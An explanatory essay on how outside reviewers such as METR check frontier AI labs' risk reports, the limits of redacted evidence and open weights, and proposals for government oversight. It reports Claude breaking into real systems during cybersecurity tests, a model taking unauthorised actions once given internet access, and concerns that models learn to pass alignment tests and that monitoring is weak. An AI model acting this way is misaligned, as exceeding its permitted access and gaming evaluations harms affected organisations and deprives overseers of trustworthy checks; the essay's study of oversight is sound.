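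Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had much less access than the reviewers at OpenAI. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from its public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

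They could not determine whether the models were aligned and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Reassurances based on models' limited abilities, including Meta's similar argument for releasing Muse Spark, weaken as models improve.

Anthropic then widened the access. From 15 October, six METR staff had nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

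Greater access gave METR more evidence that it could not share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it might help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

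Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's reviews are still evidence that it will criticise companies it depends on for access, though companies might refuse access to a tougher reviewer.

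### What open weights would have added

If OpenAI and Anthropic had published their models' weights, many more people could have tested some of the claims. Anthropic's argument depends on its models having no strong hidden abilities, and independent teams could have tried to bring out such abilities with further training. They could also have repeated the experiment on a model that no longer identified it as an evaluation, and no company could have ended their access or redacted their results.

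However, the weights would have revealed very little about OpenAI's monitoring. Whether a monitor covers a training run, or an agent can change its settings, depends on the company's code and on permissions in its systems, and someone running a copy of the model at home has access to neither. Reviewers of published weights also come too late to examine the risks from a model while a company is using it only internally, as Anthropic was with its most capable model in July.

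The break-ins by Claude show the same limit. Anthropic first reported three cases in which Claude had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of them, which staff found while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, and Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing for outside review exposed the gap before the reviewers read anything, and the evidence was in company logs that open weights would not have included.

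Publication would also have had a cost, since OpenAI could not then have restricted Astra outside its own computers.

Some of the benefit of public scrutiny could come from publishing evidence rather than models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to pass them. Because there are no agreed standards like those auditors use to check a company's accounts, she wants the evidence published so that many researchers can debate it. Her proposal applies the reasoning behind Linus's law to test results and logs instead of source code.

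### Where the companies overlap

In practice the four companies have moved closer together than their leaders' essays suggest.

| | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How serious is loss of control? | A real concern, but concentrated power worries Zuckerberg more | Altman signed the extinction statement | A real risk, though not inevitable | Serious enough to have its own warning levels |
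| What would prevent it? | Many agents checking one another; tests and monitoring | Layers of safeguards and gradual release | Character training, study of the model's workings, monitoring, laws | Better training, plus monitoring in case it fails |
| Whose values come first? | The user's, within Meta's boundaries | OpenAI's rules, then the developer's and user's wishes | A constitution that puts human oversight first | The user's wishes, within Google's rules on harm |
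| Who checks from outside? | Invited testers; anyone, for open models | METR and Redwood; anyone, for open models | METR | Invited testers; anyone, for open models |
| What would stop a release? | Too high a risk rating; the board approves the criteria | High or critical ability without adequate safeguards | Anthropic's own assessment of the risk | A critical level without adequate safeguards |

Meta, OpenAI and Google all publish some models while keeping their best ones private, and only Anthropic has kept its main models entirely closed. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, and Google has released its open Gemma models since February 2024. Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed, has a release framework and pays outside testers. Meta still differs from its rivals in how large an open model it is willing to release and in treating distribution as a safeguard against loss of control. The others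 mostly treat distribution as a decision to take once other safeguards are in place.

### The case against the closed laboratories

Anthropic kept Claude's weights private, but Claude still got into other organisations' systems. Better test environments might have kept Claude off the internet in the four cases Anthropic assessed, as LeCun argued. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledges two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a readiness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took actions nobody had authorised. Anthropic's chief executive had written most fully about the danger, but the company's training had not removed it.

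Closed models also suit their owners commercially. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead in the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. A slowdown might help preserve its lead. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

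Concentrated power is still dangerous even if the owners mean well. Amodei shares this part of Zuckerberg's worry, and says a dictator or "rogue corporate actor" could use advanced AI to dominate the world. METR might detect an owner misusing a system, but it could not take the system away.

Governments could oversee powerful AI models if they had the legal authority and expertise. Altman suggested licensing such models in 2023, and OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Small competitors may struggle, though, with rules that large companies helped to write. Anthropic's proposals have drawn similar suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a leaked draft of its preferred bill would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

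The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could do this for the models they run themselves. If they or Meta have published a model's weights, however, they could shut down only their own copies.
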